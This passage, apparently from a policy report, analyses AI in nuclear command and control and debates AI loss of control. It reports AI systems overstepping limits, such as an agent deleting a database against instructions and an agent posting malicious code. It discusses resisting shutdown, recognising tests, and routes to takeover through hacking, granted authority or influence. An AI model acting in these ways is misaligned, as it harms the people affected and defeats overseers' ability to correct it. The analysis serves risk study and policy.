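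*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Such software could help by reducing false alerts. If satellites pick up 10,000 harmless hot spots a year, lowering the software's error rate from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand would cut false alerts from ten a year to one, and officers would have less reason to grow used to ignoring alerts. But a stricter filter may also reject a real missile that looks unusual. Engineers can measure only part of that risk, because they have recordings of test launches and space rockets but none of a nuclear attack.

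AI could also match an infrared sighting to a radar track within seconds. Correll favours adding new kinds of sensor to the warning network, and he writes in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* that data from more sources would make warnings more accurate, though his answers do not mention AI. But if one program merges the satellite and radar readings before an officer sees them, the two sources are no longer independent, because a fault in that program could make both appear to confirm an attack. Officers therefore need to be able to see each set of readings separately.

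Software that looks for faults in the sensors themselves is an easier case. Agahi notes that equipment failures caused several past nuclear false alarms, and that AI could spot unusual patterns in sensor readings that suggest a malfunction. Engineers have years of data from healthy sensors for comparison, and in peacetime a wrong diagnosis leads to little more than an inspection.

Checking a warning against other intelligence is harder. Austin Long, a former Joint Staff official now at MIT, suggests in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable that AI could quickly gather data on an adversary's nuclear readiness and patrols. A warning of a massive attack is less believable if most of the enemy's submarines are in port. In a crisis, though, both sides may send their submarines to sea as a precaution, and the same check would make a false warning look more credible. Agahi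 similarly argues that software may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context to tell whether it is an attack.

AI could give a president more options in a crisis by helping planners draw up new ones rather than rely only on existing plans. Long thinks it could help with tasks such as planning bomber routes, for which the military already uses computer models. Hays goes further and suggests tools that simulate how an adversary might react to each option, including diplomatic ones. Nobody can check a forecast of Moscow's reaction the way a planner can check whether a bomber has enough fuel.

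The remaining gains are in the communications network. Submerged submarines, for instance, listen for one-way broadcasts from about ten very-low-frequency transmitter sites. Saltini and colleagues argue that people cannot reroute messages through a damaged network fast enough during an attack. According to Hays, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, is also developing software agents that defend networks on their own. But AI also gives intruders more to attack, since they can corrupt a model's training data or feed the model misleading inputs.

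### How much authority for each function

Long ranks the uses of AI in nuclear command by risk, and Hays sorts them into high, medium and low. Neither assigns levels of authority, but their reasons imply limits roughly like these:

| Function | Highest level of authority | Time available | Harm from a mistake, and whether anyone can undo it | Whether engineers can test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor analysis | Acts alone in filtering data and raising alerts | Seconds | Officers can dismiss a false alert, but a missed launch costs minutes that nobody can recover | Largely, on recorded missile tests and space launches |
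| Attack assessment | Informs | A few minutes | A wrong judgement could lead to a launch, which nobody can reverse | Only in simulation |
| Option planning | Recommends | Months in peacetime, minutes in a crisis | Planners can discard a bad option until the president orders it | Routes and timing, yes; enemy reactions, no |
| Transmission of orders | Acts alone in choosing a route, after a person has issued the order | Seconds to minutes | Staff can resend a delayed message, but an order that arrives too late may be useless | Yes, with practice messages |
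| Maintenance | Acts unless stopped in scheduling repairs | Days or weeks | Usually a wasted inspection or an idle vehicle | Yes, against repair records |
| Network defence | Acts alone in isolating infected machines, but never strikes back | Seconds | Staff can reconnect a machine, though losing a warning link in a crisis could be grave | Yes, with staged attacks on a copy of the network |

Under the advisory approach, software gets the least authority in assessing an attack, even though officers have only a few minutes to do it, because a mistake could be irreversible and nobody can test the software on a real attack. This is the main disagreement with Lowther and McGiffin, whose automatic mode would let software assess the attack precisely because time is short.

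Software that chooses the route for an order also needs limits. Hays warns that if it rearranges communications in a crisis, it could accidentally cut out key decision-makers and in effect pass their authority to whoever is still connected. It should therefore have no control over an order's recipients or content. Long considers software that would redesign an attack while it was under way. If a missile failed at launch, the software would find another to hit the same target and work out which target that would leave uncovered. He thinks this might let a country keep fewer weapons, but he puts it at the risky end of his scale even if the software needs the same presidential authorisation as a human operator.

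Maintenance looks like the safest function to give AI, and Long gives a good reason to want help with it. In 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the United States, an error that better tracking might have prevented. But Long also lists routine updates of cryptographic keys and software among the jobs for AI agents, which seems to give them too much control. The keys protect the links that carry orders, and one bad update sent everywhere at once could cut off much of the force. A person should approve those updates, even if an agent schedules all other maintenance.

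Long also writes that machine learning already helps analysts sort the satellite images behind much American targeting, that this has produced no risky results so far, and that it may help prevent errors like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. He wrote this for a meeting held 18 days before the strike on the school in Minab. Outdated information contributed to the Belgrade error and, according to press accounts, to the one in Minab. Software that compares an old target list with new images could catch such errors, but software that adds targets faster than analysts can check them would cause more, and an inventory would list both as "image analysis."

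A tool's function can also change gradually. The military may buy a program to sort images and slowly start using it to rank threats, simply because it is already installed and people like it. The roundtable report therefore proposes "firebreaks", which would require a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before a support tool could be used for a riskier function.

### The proposed risk assessment framework

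The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a standard way to assess each AI tool before it is used in nuclear command or warhead maintenance. Assessors would measure how often a model confabulates (confidently states something false) on data like what it would handle in use. Much of that data is secret, so public test scores would not be enough. Assessors would also observe operators using the tool in realistic conditions, including when tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether they rely on it too much. Finally, they would stage attacks on the software and its users together.

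Five bodies would write the framework: Strategic Command, DARPA, the Pentagon's offices for policy and for nuclear deterrence, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office would then apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the senior officials who approve military requirements for the arsenal, so that the council would weigh the risks of AI alongside its other modernisation decisions.

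The tests are well chosen, especially the one with tired operators, but the memo leaves gaps in how officials would use them. It sets no deadline for writing the framework and no score at which a tool fails. It also calls for an assessment when officials consider adding AI to a system, but not again when a model changes. This last gap matters most because, under the Pentagon's January strategy, suppliers should be able to deliver new models within 30 days of release. The choice of assessors is also a problem, because Strategic Command wants these tools for itself and the AI office exists partly to spread AI through the armed forces. The framework would be stronger if DARPA or the National Nuclear Security Administration, which the memo makes advisers during the assessment, could refuse a tool.

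### Whether the person can still judge the advice

Having AI advise while people decide protects human control only if the people deciding can tell good advice from bad. Long shows how they could gradually lose that ability. An American president now has the "Black Book", a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions. An aide could put the same pages on a tablet, then add three-dimensional displays and links to databases. The tablet might next offer information that the president seemed to want but had not requested, and finally recommend courses of action with the arguments for and against each. Long finds each step potentially reasonable but thinks each probably adds risk. After the last step, the president would still choose, but from a list that software wrote, and would have perhaps ten minutes to decide, which is too little time to draw up another list.

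Human advisers also filter what a president sees and already present only a few options, but a president can ask a general where a claim comes from and hear another general disagree. To preserve something like this when software gives the advice, Hays wants systems that lay out their reasoning in steps a commander can follow, independent teams that try to make those systems fail, and displays that encourage reflection instead of a quick yes or no. He also suggests letting cleared specialists flag and correct a system's outputs, with a record of every change. He says that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, because human oversight often collapses under time pressure. The roundtable's participants wanted evaluators to test people and software as one team, because a model that does well alone may still mislead the person using it.

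These remedies suit some kinds of advice much better than others. An officer who learns that the software has classed an object as falling debris can check the object's speed and altitude. An adviser who reads a forecast that Russia will back down after a limited strike has no comparable data to check, and a clear explanation may only make a wrong forecast more persuasive. Hays concedes that systems may become harder to explain as they grow more capable.

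Staff can spend months examining a plan that AI helped draft in peacetime, but they can hardly examine anything new in the last ten minutes before missiles land. The case for advisory AI is therefore most convincing for warning data that officers can check and plans that people review in advance, and much less convincing for fresh advice about escalation during an attack. The operator tests in the Federation's memo could help set the limit if assessors planted errors in the advice and counted how many the officers caught in the time a real attack would allow. If officers missed most of the errors, the software should stop making recommendations and show only the evidence.

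## The case that reliance on AI ends human control without any decision to end it

Some arms control groups and AI researchers doubt that limiting AI to advice will keep people in control for long. They expect staff to depend on the advice a little more each year, until a president formally makes the decision but software has already narrowed the options to one or two. No official would have chosen this outcome, though each step may have looked sensible. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams asked in September 2026 what human control would mean if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI speeds up events so much that leaders need AI to keep up.

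Governments may take these steps without noticing. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) reports that specialists at a workshop knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to put more AI into nuclear command. Four of the five main nuclear powers had declared that people should control nuclear decisions, but they had not agreed on what that requires in practice.

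### What reaches the president

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who set up the Pentagon project that became Maven, worries most about what he calls "false confidence". In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he argues that a ban on AI launching weapons is fairly easy to write, but that tracing AI through the ordinary intelligence and conventional systems whose reports nuclear commanders also read is much harder. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and a far larger number of other networks feed or could feed them. An officer in Omaha may therefore read a paragraph about Russian missile movements without knowing that one model picked the vehicles out of a photograph and another wrote the summary.

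Mistakes can also grow as they pass from one program to the next. Suppose an image model mislabels a decoy as a missile launcher. A second program then counts one more launcher outside its base, and a third raises its estimate of the enemy's readiness to fire. The officer sees three results that agree, but all three depend on the same wrong label.

Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Six months later Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help analyse and interpret large streams of data. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes the statement as a warning. It fits Shanahan's prediction that AI would influence nuclear judgements indirectly.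 It is also consistent with his observation about command systems, since a headquarters can use AI for analysis without connecting it to the systems that carry orders.

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, also expects software to offer leaders a menu of responses to an attack. In a later editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he adds that such menus may neglect "creative, human-centered solutions", which might include a telephone call or an offer to stop fighting.

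### Why people stop checking

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes Maven as condensing hours or days of targeting work into minutes. Checking a target does not speed up in the same way. If a headquarters gets 300 proposed targets a day and a proper check of each takes 40 minutes, it needs 25 analysts working eight-hour shifts. If better software doubles the number of proposals, the commander must find another 25 analysts, leave half the proposals unused or cut each check to 20 minutes. Shortening the checks is the easiest choice in a war, and it doesn't require anyone to order an end to human review.

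Something like this may have happened before the strike on the girls' school in Minab. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings appeared in the target-development platform itself. Semafor reported that recent satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older pictures had little reason to doubt the target.

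Both accounts rest on anonymous sources. If they are right, the people involved overrode the software's warning and the strike went ahead. Minab would then be a better example of the pressure to act quickly than of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having reason to doubt it.

More information can make checking harder still. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that present-day AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their existing blind spots.

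### Losing the people who could take over

Control also depends on being able to switch the software off and carry on without it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how that ability could disappear early. Once people expect a machine to take over a task, employers stop training staff to do it and young people stop learning it, so the machine becomes necessary sooner. The paper calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". Its argument concerns the economy in general, and it includes no military data.

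If Maven lets an Army corps manage with 20 people instead of 2,000, and the Army stops training the rest, turning Maven off won't bring those trained people back. The Pentagon's trouble replacing Claude was a milder form of the same problem.

Armed forces sometimes notice such losses and reverse them. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, then brought the training back within about a decade, partly because an enemy might jam or hack satellite navigation. An officer can learn to use a sextant from a book and a few weeks' practice, but rebuilding a targeting staff of 2,000 would take years, and the people who knew how to run one would be retiring.

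Competition puts those who keep spare staff or insist on slow checks at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence to fall behind those that give AI more power. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) describes the United States, China and Russia as already in such a race. The same pressure exists within an army, where a commander who insists on full checks will strike fewer targets than a colleague who does not. Carelessness is also a disadvantage in war, since bombing the wrong building wastes weapons and loses allies. But the number of targets struck is known the same evening, while an investigation into a wrong strike can take most of a year.

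### An invented crisis

The crisis below is imaginary, but armed forces use, are developing or might adopt programs like the ones in it. Agahi reports, for example, that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans software to find connections that analysts might miss between satellite, radar and other intelligence. In the scenario, it is the fourth day of a conventional war between the United States and Russia in the Baltic.

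| Time | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Two days earlier | Reports that Russian mobile launchers have left their bases; condenses 40 analysts' reports into a paragraph headed "preparations for nuclear use" | Six of the 40 analysts write that the Russians are probably hiding the launchers from air strikes, but the paragraph omits this |
| Minute 1 | Matches two infrared plumes to a missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead | Duty officers read the alert |
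| Minute 3 | Combines the launch with the earlier paragraph and rates a nuclear strike on an air base in England "highly likely" | Nobody reviews the rating separately |
| Minute 5 | Matches a radar track to the two plumes | An officer confirms that missiles are in flight |
| Minute 8 | Ranks three responses by how many launchers each would destroy: a nuclear strike, a conventional strike, waiting | Advisers brief the president from the list |
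| Minute 10 | Prepares the order for transmission | The president chooses the nuclear strike |
| Minute 14 | Records the impact | The base reports two conventional explosions |

The president gave the order, but the software had in effect settled the main question at minute 3, when it rated the attack as nuclear. At minute 5 the officer confirmed that missiles were flying, but no radar could have shown what was inside them. People had also made a decisive choice months earlier, when they told the planning program to rank the options by the number of launchers destroyed. That put waiting last, although four more minutes would have revealed the truth. A call to Moscow was never on the list because the program compared only military responses.

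An adviser could have stopped this by asking how anyone knew the warheads were nuclear. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes the related point that using nuclear weapons will always depend on "decisions of politics and war". A president would have strong political reasons to hesitate, but even a cautious one has to start from some belief about what the enemy has just done, and here the software supplied that belief.

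Nobody in the conference at minute 8 knew that the six dissenting reports existed. A human briefer in a hurry might also have left them out, but would have read them and could have mentioned them when the president asked how sure everyone was.

### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the whole state. They argue that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed two generations later. If AI did most of the work, governments would need their citizens less, even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked.

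Income and payroll taxes on individuals supply more than four fifths of American federal revenue. Proponents of this view argue that if most income came from AI instead, the government would have more reason to look after AI companies than workers. They compare this with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and depend less on their people. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might have nobody in a position to refuse. Law drafted and interpreted by AI could also become so complex that citizens would need AI to understand their own rights. Voters might have little power over the treasury or the army, even if both ran better than ever and elections continued.

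The usual remedy for one of these problems can worsen another. For instance, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them.

Norway is a reason to doubt that this outcome is inevitable. It has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions are older than its oil industry. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs their work, so its example does not show what would happen in a state that did not need its citizens' taxes or work.

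Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues' theory includes feedback that worsens the loss of human control but none that slows it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so he expects conflict and reversals rather than a steady decline. This is a good objection about jobs and taxes, because people notice when they lose their income, but it is much weaker for a classified targeting system, which voters can't see and few officials understand.

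### Whether AI differs from older machines

Commanders have relied on machines since the 1950s, because nobody can see a missile coming over the North Pole. Hays recounts that a training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 each caused a false warning of a Soviet attack. The United States kept its computers, reinforced its two-sensor rule, and kept the command that assessed warnings separate from the one that would have launched the bombers and missiles. On this record, reliance on machines is an old problem that careful organisations can manage. Shanahan concedes that some effects of AI may differ little from what came before, and thinks people who dismiss a machine on gut instinct could be just as dangerous.

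That reply works well for sensors. A model that recognises a missile plume does much the same job as older software, and a radar can check it. The reply works badly for a model that judges what an enemy intends or decides which reports a commander reads, because no instrument measures intentions. Faults in neural networks are also harder to find: in 1980 engineers could trace the false warning to a chip and replace it, but a neural network's mistake may come from millions of numbers learned together. Williams adds that commercial firms build today's AI, most of their staff do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

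People on both sides of this argument can cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose screen showed five American missiles on 26 September 1983. He judged it a false alarm and was right, since the satellites had detected sunlight on clouds. Nazir and Imtiaz think that he could overrule the system because he understood how it worked, and that an official could not do the same with an opaque model that put the chance of a launch at 94 per cent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation stresses instead that he knew the system was new and untested, and had only one alarm to consider. Petrov later said that nobody would start a war with just five missiles, which he could judge without knowing how the satellites worked.

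If Petrov's doubts came mainly from the system's newness, officers may also distrust a new AI system. The greatest danger would then come years later, after the system had been right thousands of times and the officers who remembered working without it had left.

### What would keep control with people

Kimball wants governments to bar AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans, or new targets during a nuclear war, and to keep warning software physically disconnected from launch systems. The targeting ban would have removed the ranked list at minute 8 of the invented crisis, but not the misleading paragraph or the rating. Shanahan would at least require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure is easy, but readers will ignore the label once every document carries it, so attaching the dissenting reports would help more.

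To keep their skills, staff would also have to work regularly without the software. A corps headquarters could spend one week each quarter building its target list by hand and count how many targets it could properly check. If it could barely function, the commander would learn before a war that the headquarters depended on the software. Commanders would dislike the expense, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more a limit on AI costs, the harder people will try to get around it. Williams wants independent fail-safe reviews to look for such dependence throughout the nuclear forces.

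The remaining proposals would give leaders more time. Kimball wants nuclear states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. Nazir and Imtiaz favour "default-to-delay", under which strange or uncertain data would automatically slow an alert. Either proposal might have prevented the mistaken strike in the invented crisis. But an enemy could exploit automatic delay by feeding the sensors strange data just before a real attack, so delay is safe only for a country whose weapons and communications could survive a first strike.

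An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, proposes that states set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, much as regulators do for accidents at nuclear power stations, and stop treating a human in the loop as sufficient. The proposal is attractive because it would count a misleading summary as a danger even if a person made the final decision. But the probability would be harder to estimate for nuclear command. Power station regulators have thousands of reactor-years of operation and long records of failed pumps and valves, whereas nuclear command has a handful of known false alarms, and Shanahan points out that no simulation can capture the whole system in a real crisis. Engineers could set useful limits for sensors and communications links, but they would have to guess how often a tired officer would believe a summary that leaves out the doubts.

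## The case that an AI system could take control for itself

In the invented Baltic crisis, the software did only what people had set it up to do. Some researchers fear that an AI system could instead act on its own to gain control of important assets or to stop people from taking them back. Their argument has four premises. First, training can give an AI system aims that its developers did not intend. Second, governments and companies will give capable systems access to important assets. Third, controlling those assets would help a system achieve almost any aim. Fourth, people may notice too late to reverse what has happened.

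In this argument, an AI system's "aim" is an outcome that its behaviour keeps steering towards, as a chess program steers towards checkmate. The argument does not depend on the system being conscious or malicious.

### The four premises

Developers shape an AI's aims through training rather than writing them in line by line. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Paul Christiano helped invent the version that uses people's ratings. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warn that this method rewards high-scoring answers even when they don't really help anyone.

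*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a program to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to the middle, the program ran past it to the right-hand end. The researchers could not have detected this mistake from its training score, because going right had always earned the same reward as getting the coin. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce unintended aims, but much weaker evidence that an AI system would seize a power grid.

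The premise about access is a forecast. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, expect commercial and military competition to push AI into more sensitive jobs with fewer restrictions. The Pentagon's demand for new models within 30 days of release fits that forecast. So far, though, the armed forces have mostly used AI to provide information and recommendations.

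Control of important assets would be useful to an AI system because most aims require similar means. Suppose a government tells an AI agent to keep its data centres running as cheaply as possible. The agent can't do that if someone switches it off or retrains it for another job, and it could do it better with more money and electricity. An agent that designs vaccines would also benefit from staying on, keeping its task and having more resources. Philosophers call this overlap instrumental convergence. It explains why an AI with a harmless aim might still resist correction, but it doesn't show that resisting would be worth the risk of getting caught.

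For several reasons, people might notice too late that an AI system is taking control. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's claim that AI systems can already recognise some tests and adjust their behaviour. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem", since a system may gather access for months before it does any damage. By then, a country may also depend on the system so heavily that switching it off would itself be a disaster.

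### Granted authority, hacking and influence

An AI system could gain control of an asset by using authority that people had given it, by hacking, or by influencing someone who holds authority. For example, a national grid operator might use an AI agent. If the operator lets the agent open and close switches without human approval, an unintended aim would lead directly to switching that nobody wanted. If the agent may only read outage reports, it would have to break into the control network to operate the switches itself. If it could not break in, it could still give an engineer a false forecast that made a dangerous switching action look necessary.

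Each route also needs a different defence. The operator can withdraw authority it has granted, and good network security makes hacking harder. Neither helps much against influence. To guard against that, the engineer needs independent data and a colleague who has not read the same forecast. The routes can also combine. Stix and colleagues warn that a future system might persuade poorly informed users to give it more access, which it could then use without hacking anything.

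An AI's influence could extend well beyond the systems it operates. Christiano suggested that an AI resisting a government could recruit human allies and exploit disagreements between officials, companies and the public (Gibbs). If the government then tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power. This is speculative, but similar confusion is fairly common in coups that involve only people.

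### Loss of control as a security threat

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rank uncontrolled AI alongside rival states and terrorists as a threat to national security. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. One of their scenarios is the slow growth of dependence on AI that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In another, one person releases a capable AI with the instruction to "survive and spread". The AI steals money online, as North Korea's hackers do, copies itself to scattered data centres and blackmails anyone who gets in its way.

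The third scenario that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. If an AI could do world-class research at 100 times human speed, 10,000 copies would in theory match a million researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues assume a much smaller gain, a tenfold speed-up overall, but even that would produce a decade of progress in a year. Safeguards designed for one generation of AI might fail on the next before anyone had tested them on it. They conclude that people who ran such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it. The figures are illustrative assumptions.

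Hendrycks and colleagues also expect governments to take the risk knowingly. They fear that leaders who expect a rival to win the AI race might accept a chance of disaster above ten per cent. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Loss of control is an international problem because one country's gamble would endanger all the others.

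At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of a takeover by AI systems. He is a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", and that a president who tried to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of this happening within three years, if development continued as fast as possible, at "something like a coin flip", according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*.

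Days later Christiano told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, within that year if nobody slowed down (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). These are one expert's judgements, without a calculation that others could check. However, Christiano has spent years on the problem, and his forecast could publicly prove wrong fairly soon.

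Much depends on how fast AI progresses. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Both think even a 20 per cent chance calls for a serious plan. They also disagree about what aims training produces, and so about whether the fairly good behaviour of current AI is strong evidence that far more powerful systems would treat people well.

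### Three degrees of loss of control

People use "loss of control" for anything from a deleted database to human extinction. Stix and colleagues tried to clarify the term by collecting published scenarios. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official or expert definitions, and kept the 12 that were specific enough for an estimate of economic damage. They used the estimated damage in dollars as a proxy for both the severity of each scenario (how many people it harms, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

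The result is three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm but is easy to contain. In one real case, a coding agent deleted a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here, including power cuts, pandemics and a war.
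- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects everyone. The remaining four scenarios all end in human extinction.

The line between deviation and bounded loss is $1.4 billion of damage. This is the threshold American officials set in 2011 for a cyberattack of national importance, adjusted for inflation. The least costly of the 12 scenarios would cause about $30 billion of damage. Stix and colleagues infer that writers on the subject generally mean something much worse than the failures seen so far.

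The three names are useful, but the chart behind them contains less information than it appears to. It uses one dollar figure for both the severity and the persistence of each scenario, so every point falls on a diagonal line. It therefore can't show a disaster that is severe but brief, such as a mistaken missile launch, or one that is mild but hard to stop, such as an AI that nobody can remove from a tax system. Those may be the cases that matter most for strategic assets. Stix and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest it for further research. The scenarios also include only what writers have imagined, so they can't show which outcome is most likely.

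Stix and colleagues focus their practical advice on three things a ministry can decide today, because researchers have not agreed on which abilities would let an AI escape control or how much of each is dangerous. The first is the deployment context, meaning where an AI works and what it does there. An AI that transcribes old military archives poses far less danger than one that helps choose targets. The second is how far to limit the AI's access to tools and networks, which they call "affordances". The third is what permissions to set, such as letting an agent read a website but not post on it. They would refuse AI direct control of nuclear weapons whatever the benefits.

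They doubt that such limits will last. If competition wears the limits down, they expect a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get, enough ability and access for a single malfunction to cause a loss of control. The malfunction could be a bad aim or an ordinary software fault. They argue that a disaster would then almost certainly come eventually. That is true of any constant risk, but the chance within a few decades depends heavily on the yearly rate, which nobody knows. A 1 per cent chance each year adds up to about 40 per cent over 50 years, whereas a chance of one in 10,000 adds up to half a per cent.

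### Warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, has proposed a way to track the danger. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method from intelligence agencies, whose analysts list the signs that would precede an attack and watch for them. Their seven signs for AI are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift from safe behaviour. The level of danger depends on where these signs appear and how often.

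| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two or more signs in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, deliberate concealment, or measurable harm |
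| 5 | Controls and corrections have failed, with harm on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no formal position on the current level, and it is hard to choose one using their scale. In a British government test in 2026, for example, a Claude agent posted malicious code to a real software project. The test setting suggests level 1, but the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test.

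A more serious weakness is that the scale records only what people have noticed. A system that hid its behaviour well would keep the reading low, because concealment raises the level only after someone discovers it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues themselves warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in use everywhere. A ministry could still use the scale if it decided in advance what to do at each level. For example, it could plan to withdraw an agent's permissions at level 3, while it can still manage without the agent.

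### The sceptics' case

Sceptics mostly dispute the premise that capable systems will get access to important assets. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known version of this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish what an AI can do from what people let it do. Large organisations take years or decades to change how they work, and longest where mistakes can kill people. A system would have to work reliably in less important jobs before it got authority over anything important, and any bad behaviour would probably come to light in those jobs. People can also keep using ordinary security measures, such as giving each program only the access its task requires, which would keep even a very capable program off the launch network.

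*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the US armed forces. As an Army company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid, because people operate the equipment and most of it is offline. Even the drones need someone to switch them on or load them onto a catapult. The armed forces used 8-inch floppy disks for nuclear command until 2019, so replacing this equipment with machines that an AI could run would take a very long time.

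Steckler grants for the sake of argument that an AI might want to seize power. It would then have to capture the existing arsenal, build its own, or threaten or persuade the armed forces into standing down. He thinks each is improbable because so many things would have to go right, and he expects the world to become more alert in the meantime. He takes smaller failures seriously, including agents that have already escaped test environments and hacked companies, and worries that talk of a takeover makes officers dismiss these failures too.

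This is a strong case against a sudden military takeover, especially one within a year or two, but it is weaker for the other strategic assets. An AI that controlled the internet and the power grid would have done a country grave harm even if pilots still controlled every helicopter. Software also spreads much faster than hardware, as the rapid growth in Maven's users shows. And the obstacles are not independent. An AI clever enough to deceive a general might also be good at hacking and at running a factory, so multiplying the small chances of overcoming each obstacle could understate the overall risk.

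Another objection is to the premise that control would help with almost any aim. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the classic argument relies heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI has to weigh the risk of failure. Suppose it could achieve 60 per cent of its aim by working as instructed, all of it by taking over, and none of it if the takeover failed. An attempt would make sense only if the chance of success were above 60 per cent. Restricting the AI's access lowers that chance. But if the AI expected its developers to retrain or replace it soon, it would have less to lose, so a much smaller chance might be enough.

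Both sides therefore want to restrict access, but they disagree about whether the restrictions will hold. Narayanan and Kapoor trust institutions to stay cautious where the stakes are high, while Stix and colleagues expect competition to make them less cautious over time. Christiano doubts that confinement would be enough. He told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre might be too capable for people to control. Governments can at least check whether institutions are staying cautious. A defence ministry could record every permission it gives an AI system, with its reason and expiry date. If officials renewed nearly all of them without review, the institutional caution that sceptics mainly rely on would already be failing.

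## The case that the danger is the people and companies who command the AI

An AI system that always obeyed would never seize an asset for itself, but it would seize one if ordered to. Some researchers therefore worry less about disobedience than about who gives the orders. That might be a head of state, an official inside the system, the company that trained the model, or a foreign government with legal power over that company. As armed forces and ministries hand more work to software, any of them could gain control of strategic assets without winning over the people who used to run them.

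### Leaders and insiders

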